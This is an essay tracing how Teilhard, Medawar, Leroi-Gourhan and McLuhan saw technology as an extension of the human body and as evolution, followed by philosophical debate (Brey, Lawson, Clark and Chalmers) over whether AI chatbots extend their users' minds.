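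Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, believed that evolution was heading toward a particular end. *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, shortly after his death, describes the noosphere, a layer of thought that has formed around the Earth just as the biosphere, the layer of life, formed before it. The idea later influenced McLuhan.

Teilhard believed that nothing in evolution is wholly new, so if humans are conscious, even molecules must have some trace of consciousness. He argued that this consciousness grows as matter becomes more complex, through what he called radial energy, which he distinguished from the ordinary energy of physics. In animals its growth appears as the growth of nervous systems, so he saw a main line of evolution running through the primates to us. At some point our ancestors crossed a threshold, much as water turns to steam, and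 the noosphere began. Teilhard expected the process to continue until individual minds converged in a supreme consciousness that he called Omega. Each would remain a person, because love would join them centre to centre.

In 1961 Medawar published a ferocious review, also titled *The Phenomenon of Man*. He called most of the book "nonsense", and said that its author could be excused of dishonesty only because he had first deceived himself. The review makes two serious objections. The first is that Teilhard asked readers to treat the book as a scientific treatise, but used words such as "energy" and "force" as metaphors while relying on the authority they have in physics. He described consciousness as a form of energy on one page, and elsewhere as a dimension or something made of particles. The second is that there is no evidence for a main line of evolution. Teilhard set plants aside because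 they have no nervous systems, and a trend toward larger brains is unsurprising if one considers only the lineages in which brains grew.

Less hostile readers also had doubts. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought Teilhard owed his success to a movement against reducing human beings to the terms of natural science, and he sympathised with that movement. But in a 1960 review, excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), he complained that the book was so ambiguous that people with opposite views could read it "with equal enthusiasm". *The Significance of Teilhard de Chardin*, a sympathetic account, reports the suggestion that Teilhard's vision came from a boyhood intuition and not from his scientific work. The vision could still be true in that case, but it would be a poor fit for a scientific treatise.

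Teilhard's defenders can best reply by building on Medawar's own concessions. He accepted that evolution often, though not always, increases the "degree of integration" of living things, and that a fertilised human egg contains richer instructions than a bacterium. In *Technology and Evolution* he went further, calling cultural changes "directional and integrative" because each generation builds on the level already reached. A defender could therefore give up radial energy and conscious molecules and still point out that the most complex organisms have become more complex over time, and that humanity now shares a growing store of knowledge that no single brain could hold. On this reading, the noosphere is roughly Medawar's exosomatic heredity on a planetary scale.

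This reply works for the noosphere but not for Omega. Life began with simple forms, so even undirected change would sometimes have produced more complex ones, while most organisms could have stayed simple, as bacteria have. The fact that the most complex organisms have become more complex over time therefore does not show that anything is pulling evolution towards a goal. The growth of shared knowledge also does not mean that separate minds will fuse, and by Medawar's own account that growth could reverse.

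### Leroi-Gourhan's sequence

The French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan also saw a direction in evolution, but only in humans and the material record of what they made. In *Le Geste et la parole* (1964), published in English as *Gesture and Speech* (1993), he argued that humans had moved the functions of the body into outside objects one after another, a process he called exteriorisation.

Evolution outside the body began with tools. Apes cut with their incisors, crush with their molars and dig with their nails. *Gesture and Program*, the chapter that sets out this sequence, describes how early humans transferred these actions to choppers, pounding stones and digging sticks, which the hand then drove. The spear-thrower, a hooked stick in use by about 13,000 BC, moved part of the arm's movement outside the body too, working like an extra elbow and forearm. People next handed over motive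 power to oxen, wind and water, and in the nineteenth century to steam. A steam engine still needed a worker to feed and correct it, because it had neither a hand nor a brain. Control passed to machines more gradually, from the cams inside clockwork figures to the Jacquard loom of the early nineteenth century, which wove whatever pattern its punched cards specified.

People also moved memory outside the body. Writing stored what a society could not trust to speech, and printing then produced more than anyone could remember, so readers needed indexes and later card files. Machines could sort punched cards, and electronic computers could compare the stored facts and weigh possible answers. Reasoning was the next function to move outside the body. Leroi-Gourhan wrote in 1964 that machines would soon overtake the human brain in memory and rational judgment, and that doubters were like an archer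 laughing at the idea of the crossbow. He said people would have to get used to being less clever than their machines, just as their teeth are weaker than a millstone.

The order is less tidy than this outline suggests. Writing is thousands of years older than the steam engine, so memory began to move outside the body long before muscle power had finished doing so. Fine handling, one of the oldest human skills, was among the last to move to machines. Leroi-Gourhan also stressed that old stages continue after new ones begin, since building an automatic machine still involves filing metal and coiling wire by hand. The sequence is more accurate as a rough account of when each function moved outside the body on a large scale.

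He was more definite than Medawar about the speed of change. Human bodies had hardly changed in 30,000 years, while tools now changed with every generation. This made the individual human "a living fossil", with the body of a reindeer hunter in a world of engines and exhaust fumes.

Leroi-Gourhan argued that machines would need judgment, feelings and the ability to reproduce before they could succeed us. If they did, humans could only withdraw into "the paleontological twilight". He thought this unlikely and saw the threat in our own species, since robots would hunt people only if other people had set them to do it. He also worried, though less, that in a thousand years humans would have nothing left to exteriorise and would find their old bones and muscles a burden, as Bernal had found limbs in 1929.

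Leroi-Gourhan was more concerned about a more immediate loss, as machines took over skilled manual work and left many workers to push buttons. The hand would take millennia to degenerate, but he believed that its activity was closely tied to the balance of the brain, and that a person who never had to "think with one's fingers" lacked part of a normal human mind. The defender of machines in *Erewhon* had feared that the whole body would wither over many generations, whereas Leroi-Gourhan thought the damage could appear within a single lifetime. In this chapter, however, he asserts the link between hand and brain more than he demonstrates it.

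At the end of the book he called Teilhard's vision powerful mysticism with the marks of every apocalypse. He remarked that humanity might have to wait thousands of years for Omega and would have to organise itself in the meantime. People might instead accept life as well-kept cells in an artificial society, in which case the species would need a new Latin name. Or they could decide to remain *sapiens*, which would mean rethinking the size of the population, its treatment of other living things and the individual's place in society. He expected people to attempt something like this within the next century, because the species was so close to its origins that it would still seek the balance that had made it human.

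## McLuhan and the shift from biology to technology, 1962 to 1980

Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian professor of English, published *Understanding Media* in 1964, the same year as Leroi-Gourhan's book. His account of how people move their faculties outside the body became far more famous. He argued that every technology extends some part of a human being. People had extended their bodies in space during the mechanical ages, he wrote, and electric technology had since extended the central nervous system around the planet. He believed that people were approaching "the final phase of the extensions of man", in which technology would simulate consciousness and extend the creative process of knowing to all of society.

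McLuhan imagined computers enlarging and joining human consciousness, not a machine with a mind of its own. He wondered whether the human family might become "a single consciousness". He left open whether this would be good, because he thought nobody could judge one extension without considering all the others.

The book made him a celebrity. General Motors paid him well to tell its executives that cars were a thing of the past, according to the introduction to his interview with Playboy (1969). The interview is easier to follow than his books, which are full of puns, aphorisms and abrupt changes of subject. In it, McLuhan said that he had no commitment to any theory, including his own, and would discard any statement that events did not support. That makes his views hard to identify, but he repeated a few claims so often in the 1960s that it is fair to treat them as his.

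### What counts as a medium

McLuhan used "medium" to mean any technology that extends the human body or senses, "from clothing to the computer", as he told Playboy. The wheel extends the foot, and clothing, houses and city walls extend the skin. Telegraphs, radio and television extend the nervous system, since they link distant people almost as nerves link the parts of a body. Kapp had made the same comparison, but McLuhan, like Butler, required only that a tool do the organ's work, so a wheel could extend the foot without looking like one.

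Some technologies do not fit McLuhan's idea that technologies extend the human body. Lachance (1996) argues in *Proxemics and Prosthetics* that the contraceptive pill is one of them, because people swallow it and it does not extend an organ. McLuhan treated the pill as a step backwards, a device that turned people into nineteenth-century machines.

McLuhan used his most famous phrase, "the medium is the message", to argue that an extension affects people by changing the scale, pace or pattern of their lives, and hardly at all through what they use it for. Railways made existing kinds of travel faster and larger in scale, which created new kinds of cities, work and leisure, whatever freight the trains carried. A factory changed its workers' relations with one another in the same way whether it made cornflakes or Cadillacs.

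McLuhan was attacking the view that technology is neutral. General David Sarnoff, the American broadcasting executive, had said that the products of science are neither good nor bad in themselves and that their value depends on how people use them. McLuhan answered that one could say the same of the smallpox virus. His reply works against the idea that only use matters, since some things have effects that no user chooses. But it does not establish his own claim that uses make almost no difference to how people live together. Railways may enlarge cities whether they carry soldiers to a war or families to the seaside, but those uses also affect people's lives in very different ways.

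### Numbness and amputation

McLuhan explained how extensions arise in a chapter called "The Gadget Lover". It begins with the Greek myth of Narcissus, who gazed at his reflection in the water. McLuhan thought the point of the story was that Narcissus mistook the reflection for another person, not that he fell in love with himself, as people usually say. McLuhan connected the name with the Greek word *narcosis*, meaning numbness, and argued that people are likewise fascinated by their tools and do not recognise them as parts of themselves.

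McLuhan borrowed a mechanism from medicine. In his account, the researchers Hans Selye and Adolphe Jonas held that when the body cannot locate or avoid the cause of an irritation, it protects itself by cutting off the affected part, a response called autoamputation.

McLuhan applied the idea to inventions such as the wheel. In his account, writing and money speed up trade, so people have heavier loads to move and their feet come under strain. The nervous system responds by isolating the overworked function, and people transfer it to the wheel. The wheel does only one of the things that feet do, but much more intensely. The increased intensity would itself be a shock, and people can bear it only because they become numb to it. Faster transport then creates new strains, which lead to more inventions.

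"Amputation" is a metaphor. It could mean that a faculty declines when people stop using it, as when someone who drives everywhere loses strength in their legs. Leroi-Gourhan feared that the hand would decline in this way. McLuhan was more interested in a loss of awareness. The driver thinks of the car as a mere convenience and stops noticing how cars have rearranged the city and the working day.

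McLuhan's evidence for numbness was thin. He described the audiac, a dental device that plays noise through headphones, which the patient turns up until the drill stops hurting. If the device works as he said, a strong stimulus to one sense can briefly dull another, but that is very different from a society going numb for decades to the effects of the wheel. He also acknowledged that Selye and Jonas had not intended to explain human invention, so the link between their theory of disease and his theory of technology was his own.

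He added that each extension changes the balance among the senses. He wrote that sensation always adds up to 100 per cent, so a technology that intensifies hearing must also affect touch, taste and sight. He claimed that television had made Europeans more visual, while in America it had weakened the dominance of sight and awakened an interest in spoken languages and food. McLuhan attributed these opposite effects to the different balances the two cultures had started with. But he offered no way of measuring the balance beforehand, so almost any effect of television would have fitted the theory.

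Electric technology worried McLuhan more than the wheel did. In his view, the body's organs had shielded the central nervous system, and people had now put a working model of that system outside themselves. He suggested that this might be "a desperate and suicidal autoamputation", done because centuries of mechanisation had overstimulated people. He argued that an exposed nervous system must go numb or die, and he saw that numbness in the apathy of his time.

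### Servomechanisms and sex organs

A servomechanism is a device that continually adjusts itself to follow a signal, as power steering follows a driver's movements of the wheel. McLuhan claimed that a person paddling a canoe is the servomechanism of the canoe, as a cowboy is of his horse and an executive of his clock. He reasoned that nobody can use a tool without adapting to it. A paddler has to sit and move in the way the canoe requires. McLuhan wrote that we end up serving our tools "as gods or minor religions" by using them every day without noticing how we adapt to them.

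McLuhan could accept that the paddler decides where the canoe goes, because adapting to a tool is compatible with choosing what to do with it. *McLuhan as Liberator of the Technologically Determined*, an essay on his work, describes someone living inside a complete virtual world who can act within the simulation but depends on a larger system that they cannot affect. The executive is in a milder version of the same position, since he can decide what to do at ten o'clock but cannot easily choose to live in a society that does not run by the clock.

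McLuhan then wrote that people become "the sex organs of the machine world", as bees are for plants. People build and improve machines, which lets the machines evolve new forms, and in return people receive wealth, as bees receive nectar.

The Erewhonian treatise had used the same comparison to show that machines could reproduce with outside help. Taken literally, the comparison means that the machines are the ones evolving and humans have become part of their reproductive system. But in the same passage McLuhan wrote that technology perpetually modifies people, who in turn find new ways of modifying it. He told Playboy that the relationship was symbiotic and that "new technology breeds new man". In this view both sides change, much as bees and flowers have adapted to each other.

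McLuhan's comparison is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Bees and flowers pass their adaptations on through their genes, but children of the television age are born no different from children of the age of print, and each generation has to be changed anew by growing up with television. The comparison also leaves out deliberate choice. Bees do not design flowers, whereas engineers vary machines on purpose and choose which versions to keep, which makes them closer to pigeon breeders than to pollinators.

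McLuhan's comparison of people to bees serving the "machine world" also conflicts with his main thesis. If machines are extensions of the human body, there is no separate machine world to serve. McLuhan warned against regarding extensions "as really out there and really independent of us", which he called the attitude of Narcissus. Perhaps the bee is best read as a picture of how numb people behave. They serve their own creations as if these were another species because they have forgotten that they made them. McLuhan qualified the image with "as it were", which suggests that he did not mean it literally.

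### Statements that evolution had moved

McLuhan also made the bolder claim that evolution had moved from living bodies to technology. Two collections document how often he said so. *Evolution* (2024), on the website McLuhan's New Sciences, lists dated statements from the 1950s to the 1970s. *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations* (2026), by William Kuhns, gathers 7,534 remarks, some from unpublished letters.

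An early statement of the idea that evolution had shifted from biology to technology appears in the essay "Humpty Dumpty, Automation and TV", which McLuhan's New Sciences dates to 1962 and Kuhns to the summer of 1963. McLuhan wrote that by the end of the first phase of the Industrial Revolution, people had extended most of their physical organs in metal, and Samuel Butler could argue that evolution had passed from the biological to "the mechanical plane". In *Understanding Media*, McLuhan again cited Butler for the insight that evolution had sped up enormously by moving to machines.

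He returned to the subject in two lectures at Fordham University in New York in September 1967. On the 20th he said that the evolutionary process "no longer belongs to the biology of our bodies" and now took place in the environments people had made. He said television, computers, telephones and radio could compress millions of years of evolution into seconds. On the 28th he called these environments a greater step than anything in the whole biological past.

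By 1968 McLuhan was repeating the claim in similar words. McLuhan's New Sciences finds the sentence "The evolutionary process has shifted from biology to technology" in his letters to the literary critic I. A. Richards, on 12 July 1968, and to the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, on 6 May 1969. He used nearly the same words in a November 1968 review of a book by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. In the version of the Maritain letter that Kuhns prints, McLuhan adds that the shift had occurred "in an eminent degree since electricity". In the 1969 interview he described the new extensions and the environments they create as "the central manifestations of the evolutionary process".

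McLuhan was less consistent about when the shift had happened. In the essay on Humpty Dumpty, he placed it in the Industrial Revolution, and in the letter to Maritain, he placed most of it after the arrival of electricity. In the review of Fromm, he dated it to 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. He thought satellites had put the whole planet inside a man-made environment, so that nature in the old sense had ended. These dates are compatible if the shift was gradual, but then no single invention can have caused it.

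The best clue to McLuhan's meaning is in the Fordham lectures, where he said that the body now makes its environment instead of fitting into one. Other animals had adapted to their surroundings over many generations, while people now altered theirs and had to live with the effects within a few years. This is close to the biological idea of niche construction, and it describes modern life reasonably well.

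McLuhan's talk of millions of years in seconds is harder to defend. Evolution has no standard amount of change per year, so technological change can't be converted into years of evolution. "Shifted" is also too strong if it implies that biological evolution has stopped. Medawar thought that slow genetic heredity and fast exosomatic heredity ran side by side, which explains the speed of technological change without requiring biological evolution to stop. McLuhan's phrase "in an eminent degree" may mean that he would have agreed.

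### What he took from Butler and Teilhard

McLuhan had been reading Butler for more than a decade before he wrote of a shift from biology to technology, and at first he read Butler as a warning. In *The Mechanical Bride* (1951), his first book, he credited Butler with seeing in *Erewhon* that machines were becoming more like organisms while the people who minded them became rigid and thoughtless. In the same passage, which Kuhns includes, McLuhan reasoned that if a great horseman takes on something of the character of his interests, crowds who spend their days with machines much more powerful than they are must do so far more. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage Kuhns also quotes, he predicted that a factory would soon produce cars without human aid as naturally as the liver secretes bile.

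The tone had changed by the 1960s. McLuhan told Playboy that he had once loathed machinery and equated the Industrial Revolution with original sin, but had come to find this attitude useless. He now treated Butler as an authority on how technology develops, without mentioning that Butler had called the idea of machines supplanting humanity absurd. He also combined the two views that Butler had set against each other in *Erewhon*, arguing in the Humpty Dumpty essay that evolution passes to machines because they extend human organs.

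McLuhan took from Teilhard the idea that electric communication was an event in the history of life. Kuhns quotes a 1961 essay that credits Teilhard with correctly defining "the major change of our age". In *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), McLuhan quoted a passage in which Teilhard calls the discovery of electromagnetic waves a "prodigious biological event", because it lets each person be present everywhere at once. In an August 1963 letter, which Kuhns also prints, McLuhan described the extension of the nervous system by electromagnetism as a persistent theme of *The Phenomenon of Man*.

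The journalist Tom Wolfe, quoted in First Things's *McLuhan and Teilhard*, believed the debt went further. He equated Teilhard's noosphere with McLuhan's "seamless web of experience", and Teilhard's coming single civilisation with McLuhan's "global village". He suggested that McLuhan avoided mentioning Teilhard in public because the Church doubted Teilhard's orthodoxy and secular social scientists would have disapproved. That cannot be quite right, since McLuhan named and quoted Teilhard in a well-known book. But he did keep some distance, introducing the quotation as the "lyrical testimony of a very Romantic biologist".

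McLuhan was blunter in a 1972 letter to the economic historian Tom Easterbrook, writing that he was not a fan of Teilhard and found "the evolutionary stuff very tiresome". According to the text in Kuhns, he objected to the idea that anything is better because it comes later. In 1974 he told an interviewer that natural selection goes in all directions at once and that there had never been a "chain of being", the old ranking of creatures from lowest to highest.

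These remarks count against the Center for Christogenesis's essay *Marshall McLuhan*, which presents him as a prophet of Teilhard's vision. But the essay draws on McLuhan's 1969 Playboy interview, where his views closely resemble Teilhard's. He said there that computers might let people bypass language and join in a universal consciousness, which he compared to the mystical body of Christ, and that humans enable machines to evolve "to higher forms". Either he changed his mind after 1969 or he used Teilhard's picture of the future while rejecting the law of progress behind it. The second is possible, because someone can hope for a united humanity without thinking that evolution guarantees it.

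### Whether extension implies evolution

McLuhan wrote as if the claim about evolution followed from the claim about extension. In *Understanding Media*, he wrote that technology has the character of organic evolution "because all technologies are extensions of our physical being". In a July 1964 letter to William French of the *Globe and Mail*, which appears in Kuhns, he said that all technologies extend our physical and sensory lives and that, "in short", any new technology is a biological mutation.

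The step needs another premise, because a thing can extend the body without evolving. If a people made the same digging stick for ten thousand years, the stick would extend the arm all that time, but the sticks would not have evolved. Not every change in a body is evolution, either. A blacksmith's arm grows stronger with use, but that changes one individual, not a population. If machines are parts of our bodies, as McLuhan held, improving them could be more like exercise than mutation.

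Something can also evolve without being an extension of anybody. Alfred Marshall's imaginary self-copying machines would do so, and the test-tube RNA in Spiegelman's experiments did. Someone could therefore accept that technology evolves and deny that it is an extension of humanity, or the reverse.

McLuhan argued that new technology keeps appearing because each invention creates new stresses and needs in the people who use it, and these prompt further inventions in "a ceaseless process". Adaptations in nature can likewise create new problems for the organisms that have them. But his argument explains only where variants come from. To show that technology evolves by selection, he would also have needed to explain how designs pass from one generation of makers to the next and why some spread at the expense of others. Medawar had described how makers inherit designs, and the history of the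 violin shows that makers can also select among them.

With those additions, both claims can be true. The evolving population would then consist of people and their tools, as in Butler's 1865 essay, and a new tool would count as a variation in that joint system. Humans would still be half of what was evolving, so it would be wrong to say that evolution had left them behind.

McLuhan came close to this view in *Counterblast* (1969), where he wrote that evolution in the electric age had become, in words that Kuhns quotes, "a part of the consensus of human consciousness" and was no longer an involuntary response of organisms to new conditions. This would give people a good deal of control over evolution. That is hard to reconcile with his belief that most people are too numb to notice how technology affects them, unless he meant that the electric age had only made such control possible.

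### The four laws of media

In the 1970s McLuhan condensed his ideas into four laws, which he thought applied to everything people make. Each artefact enhances something, makes something obsolete, retrieves something previously obsolete, and reverses into something else when pushed to its limit. *The Global Village* (1989), a posthumous book with Bruce Powers, applies the laws to many cases, including the wheel, whose entry Kuhns reproduces.

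The wheel enhances locomotion. It makes the sled, the roller and the greased skid obsolete in the sense that they lose their leading role, though people still ride sleds on snow. Under retrieval, the entry lists "roads as rivers", with the moving pavement as an example, as well as skis and snowmobiles. The idea seems to be that a moving pavement carries passengers as a river carries a boat, while skis and snowmobiles bring back the sliding motion that wheels had displaced.

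In McLuhan's account, the wheel pushed to its limit reverses into the aeroplane, by way of the bicycle. *Understanding Media* traces the beginning of aerodynamics to the placing of two wheels in line, which produced a vehicle that has to balance. McLuhan thought it no accident that the Wright brothers, who built the first successful aeroplane, were bicycle mechanics. The change is a reversal because a wheel needs a road, while an aeroplane in flight needs none and moves like a bird or a fish.

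This is an illuminating way to organise the history of transport, but it would have been little help in predicting it. Someone who knew only the wheel could have filled in the fourth law with the traffic jam, in which too many devices for moving faster leave everyone standing still. That is as good a reversal as the aeroplane. McLuhan's own forecasts about transport were poor. He told Playboy in 1969 that antigravity technology would soon replace the car, and that New York, Chicago and Los Angeles would disappear like the dinosaur.

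The laws are incomplete as a theory of evolution because they leave out inheritance and competition among variants. Obsolescence is something like one species crowding out another, but retrieval has no close biological parallel, since extinct species do not come back.

McLuhan's idea of retrieval, however, sets him apart from anyone who expects a simple climb to a next stage. He foresaw a future that was partly a return to the past, and he did not think it was better because it came later. In another letter to Maritain in May 1969, which Kuhns prints, he wrote that the printing press had scrapped manuscript culture and brought back antiquity, and that electricity was scrapping print culture and bringing back "the most primitive modes of awareness". He expected television and computers to return people to something like tribal life, with less privacy, less individualism and more involvement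 in one another's lives. His account of tribal life was a sweeping generalisation about thousands of different societies.

### Kuhns's hopeful reading and McLuhan's warnings

McLuhan died in 1980, and his admirers and critics have disagreed ever since about whether he was promoting the changes he described. Kuhns gives a hopeful reading in *The Fourth Brain* (2024), writing that McLuhan never saw anything in the history or future of technology that humans should find "alien or alienating". In many years of collecting McLuhan's passages, Kuhns has not found one that treats the computer as a competitor or a threat to humanity.

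Kuhns's strongest evidence is McLuhan's remark about a conscious computer. McLuhan thought the computers of 1964 only seemed to think. If one ever did become conscious, he wrote, it would still extend our consciousness, as a telescope extends our eyes or a dummy extends a ventriloquist. The dummy worries Kuhns, because in many stories the puppet turns on its master. He wonders whether McLuhan half-suspected that a conscious computer might act independently. McLuhan gave little sign of this in the passage, but he didn't argue against the possibility either, because he assumed that whatever begins as an extension remains one.

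Kuhns imagines the computer as a "fourth brain" on top of the three evolutionary layers that the neuroscientist Paul MacLean described in the human brain: the reptilian, the mammalian and the neocortex. He connects this with McLuhan's 1965 prediction of a personal computer the size of a hearing aid, which would process private experience through everyone's shared experience, "the way dreams do now".

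In a 1975 talk, McLuhan attributed to Medawar the remark that technology is the most human thing about us, and said only that people might take "some reassurance" from it. Kuhns, whose dictionary includes the talk, uses the remark as another key quotation from McLuhan and cites him as announcing it that year.

The word "alienating" is also a mistake. In the introduction to *Understanding Media*, McLuhan wrote of three thousand years of increasing "alienation in the technological extensions of our bodies". He believed electric media would reverse this particular alienation by involving people in one another's lives, which may be what Kuhns has in mind. But McLuhan thought electric media brought their own dangers. He wrote that electric technology requires "utter human docility", and in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* he warned that as our senses go outside us, "Big Brother goes inside". A 1965 essay,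 which Kuhns excerpts, describes whole populations reacting to new environments with the precision of marionettes.

McLuhan's most specific warning was about ownership. He argued that people who let private companies profit from "taking a lease on our eyes and ears and nerves" have no rights left. He compared it to handing over a common language to a corporation, or giving a company a monopoly on the earth's atmosphere. If broadcasting is part of the public's nervous system, then its owners act directly on the public's nerves, and it makes little sense for them to say they are giving the public what it wants.

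These passages are consistent with Kuhns's claim that McLuhan never saw the computer as a rival, but they make that claim less comforting. A technology can come entirely from humans and still take away people's control over their lives, because the people who control it may not be the people whose faculties it extends. McLuhan did not describe machines succeeding humanity, but he feared that people would lose their autonomy to other people and to habits nobody had chosen.

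In the 1969 interview, McLuhan also declared political democracy "finished" and suggested that computers could stabilise the emotional climate of whole nations by adjusting what people saw and heard. Italy might get five hours less television during an election, to encourage newspaper reading, and Venezuela an extra 25 hours, to calm feelings that radio had stirred up. When the interviewer asked how this differed from brainwashing, McLuhan conceded that it could be brainwashing "or far worse". He said he did not want to be like a physicist praising nuclear energy days before the bombing of Hiroshima. But he dismissed such fears as useless and thought the programming could be constructive.

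When *Playboy* asked McLuhan for his private opinion of the changes, he said he viewed them with "total personal dislike and dissatisfaction". He still thought a rich and creative society might come out of them, and saw grounds for both optimism and pessimism. In a 1977 interview that Kuhns quotes in *McLuhan on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he rejected the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" and called himself "an apocalyptic".

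McLuhan's remedy was for people to understand what media were doing to them. Those who did could anticipate and control the effects, he said, while those who did not would be slaves. *Understanding Media* promises "an increase of human autonomy" on these grounds. He thought artists noticed these effects decades before anyone else and could prepare others for them.

Lachance points to a more ordinary source of insight that McLuhan neglected. Following the zoologist Hans Hass, he notes that people can put their artificial organs down. Someone who has worked with and without a tool can tell others how the two compare, so numbness need not be permanent. McLuhan's partial answer was that earlier extensions were piecemeal but electric technology was total, and that nobody could escape it except by fleeing to a hermit's cave. It is easier to leave a canoe on the shore than to spend a month in a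 society without electricity. But people who remember life before a technology arrived can still make the comparison for a generation or so.

Understanding how television holds their attention may be enough for viewers to break the habit of watching, but it does not give them ownership of the station. McLuhan told Playboy that individuals were helpless against changes in their environment and that only society as a whole could respond, though no society had ever known enough to do so. He hoped for a worldwide programme of education. He also recommended decentralisation as a counterweight to electric media, but his example was splitting large universities into groups of autonomous colleges.

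## Whether AI is still an extension, 1993 to 2026

McLuhan assumed that whatever begins as an extension of a person remains one. That is easy to accept for a telescope but harder for software that works for days without its user. McLuhan never defined "extension", and philosophers who tried to from the 1990s onwards disagreed about what a tool extends. Kapp had said that tools extend the organs of the body. Followers of the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty say they extend the lived body, meaning the body as a person experiences it, as when a blind man feels the pavement through the tip of his cane. Others say tools extend our intentions or our capabilities.

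### What a tool extends

Brey collected counterexamples to the theories that match tools with organs. Kapp expected a tool to share an organ's form, but fishing nets and aeroplanes do not. Comparing nets to webbed fingers or wings to outstretched arms does not support Kapp's theory, because anything resembles anything else in some respect, and human organs can hardly have inspired these inventions. McLuhan required only that a tool do an organ's work, but electric light does not meet even this weaker condition, because no human organ gives off even a modest amount of light. Explosives and roads have no counterpart in the body either. Saying that explosives "transform matter", as hands do, makes the theory so abstract that it is almost uninformative.

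According to Brey, the philosopher David Rothenberg thought in *Hand's End* (1993) that tools mainly extend intentions, because people who make something put their desires into the world. Tools also change those desires, since new means lead people to want new things. But Rothenberg thought technology could extend only the faculties that people understand mechanically, such as sight, and not judgment, morality or "the sense of place".

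Brey found it hard to see how an intention could be extended, so he argued instead that artefacts add to the means people already have, in their own bodies and minds, of getting what they want. Someone who can't reach an apple ten feet up an unclimbable tree could get it with a ladder, a long stick or a chainsaw. Some artefacts amplify what the body already does, as clothing adds to the warmth of the skin. Others, such as lighters and magnets, give people powers they never had, so electric light is no longer a counterexample.

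Brey's repaired thesis has no obvious counterexamples only because it is so broad. He accepts that stones, horses and other people can be extensions. In his example, a landlord who cannot work out how much rice his fields need hires an expert, who extends the landlord's mind. Brey's largest example is what the historian Lewis Mumford called a megamachine, a system of workers, animals and tools that an absolute monarch could use to build pyramids or fight wars. The workers extended the monarch's powers although they had minds and wishes of their own. On this definition, AI could have a mind, or rebel, and still be an extension.

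The Cambridge economist Clive Lawson wanted a narrower definition. He points out in *Technology and the extension of human capabilities* (Lawson, 2010) that having a function cannot be what makes something technology, since food and art arguably have functions too. In an earlier paper, *An Ontology of Technology* (Lawson, 2008), he defines technology as material objects whose own physical powers people harness to extend what they can do. A photocopier counts because its structure does the copying, but a passport does not, because its power to get someone across a border depends on relations between travellers, officials and states. Toys do not count either, because a child who has learned a skill from a toy keeps the skill when the toy is gone, whereas someone who loses a technical object also loses the capability, at least until they find a replacement.

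### Otto's notebook

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can literally be part of someone's mind. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells their main example. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has dementia, writes new information in a notebook and looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. As *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* explains, they concluded that both people believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before Inga recalled it or Otto looked it up, just as we believe many things we are not currently thinking about.

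They defended this with a parity principle, which *Extended active inference* quotes. Under this principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it works in a way we would call cognitive "were it done in the head".

On its own, the principle might make every library part of its readers' minds, so Clark and Chalmers listed the features that made Otto's notebook special. He uses it constantly, can easily access its information and automatically trusts what he finds there. The information is also there because he consciously accepted it earlier. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this last condition was necessary, since people seem to pick up some ordinary beliefs without noticing. *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* argues for replacing that condition.

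Clark has since applied the idea to AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which combine brains with non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we see the threats and promises of the coming age. According to New Scientist, he worries that people who extend their minds into generative AI and other online services will be vulnerable if those services become unavailable, for example in a power cut. If his theory is right, losing such a service could be more like losing part of one's memory than losing a book.

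Supporters of embedded cognition raise a serious objection. They agree that people think with the help of tools but, as *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, they deny that the tools become parts of the mind. Oxygen also helps people think, yet nobody regards it as part of their mind. The objection is particularly strong against generative AI, because a chatbot can produce an argument that its user could not have thought of and does not understand, whereas Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote in it.

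Nyholm (2023) raises a similar alternative, that AI might merely enable people "to behave in artificially intelligent ways" without extending their minds. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay has behaved like a good essayist without becoming one. Asking whether the student can explain and defend the essay is a more informative test of whether the chatbot was part of the student's mind than taking the chatbot away. Otto would also be lost without his notebook, so removing the chatbot would not settle the question.

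### A calculator, a letter and an agent

Most of these theories count a calculator as an extension. Kapp's is the main exception, because a calculator does not look like any organ. For McLuhan, a calculator speeds up something that people do in their heads, and Rothenberg classed it as a "tool of abstraction". Brey sees user and calculator as a "symbiotic unit" that does the sum together, because someone has to know which operations to perform and in what order. The calculator also passes Lawson's test, since people who rely on it for long sums lose the ability to do them when they put it away. Clark and Chalmers set a stricter standard, under which a calculator that someone borrows once a year is a useful tool but not part of their mind. One in daily use comes closer, although the user has not already accepted its answer to a new sum.

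Suppose next that a woman asks a chatbot to write to her neighbour about his barking dog. The chatbot picks a firm tone and adds a threat to call the council. McLuhan could still say that the chatbot extends her power to write. Brey could compare it to a hired secretary, provided the letter does what she wanted. If she argues with the draft and rewrites it, she and the chatbot are working together, much as an eye works with a telescope. If she sends it unread, the chatbot has replaced her writing, but Brey counts replacement as extension too. By Lawson's test, someone who could not have written the letter alone has gained a capability, while a fluent writer may have gained only time.

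This case is a problem for Rothenberg's theory, because deciding how firm to be with a neighbour takes judgment, which he thought technology could not extend. He could say that the chatbot only imitates judgment, but the woman is still relying on it to decide something she would otherwise have had to judge herself.

The draft also fails at least one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. The woman cannot have accepted its sentences in the past, because nobody had written them. If she checks the letter carefully, she does not trust it automatically the way Otto trusts his notebook. If she sends it unread, she does trust it automatically, but she may have made a threat she never thought of, so the threat was not already hers in the way the address was already Otto's.

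The process of writing might still be partly hers. When an unplanned phrase occurs to a writer, people treat it as her own thought, and by the parity principle a phrase on the screen may count as hers too. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces a term for this middle ground between intention and extension, with drawing and writing as examples. The writer has a rough aim, and the system supplies some of what she then comes to mean. The paper also discusses the risk that people's creative abilities will weaken or that they will feel alienated from what they make.

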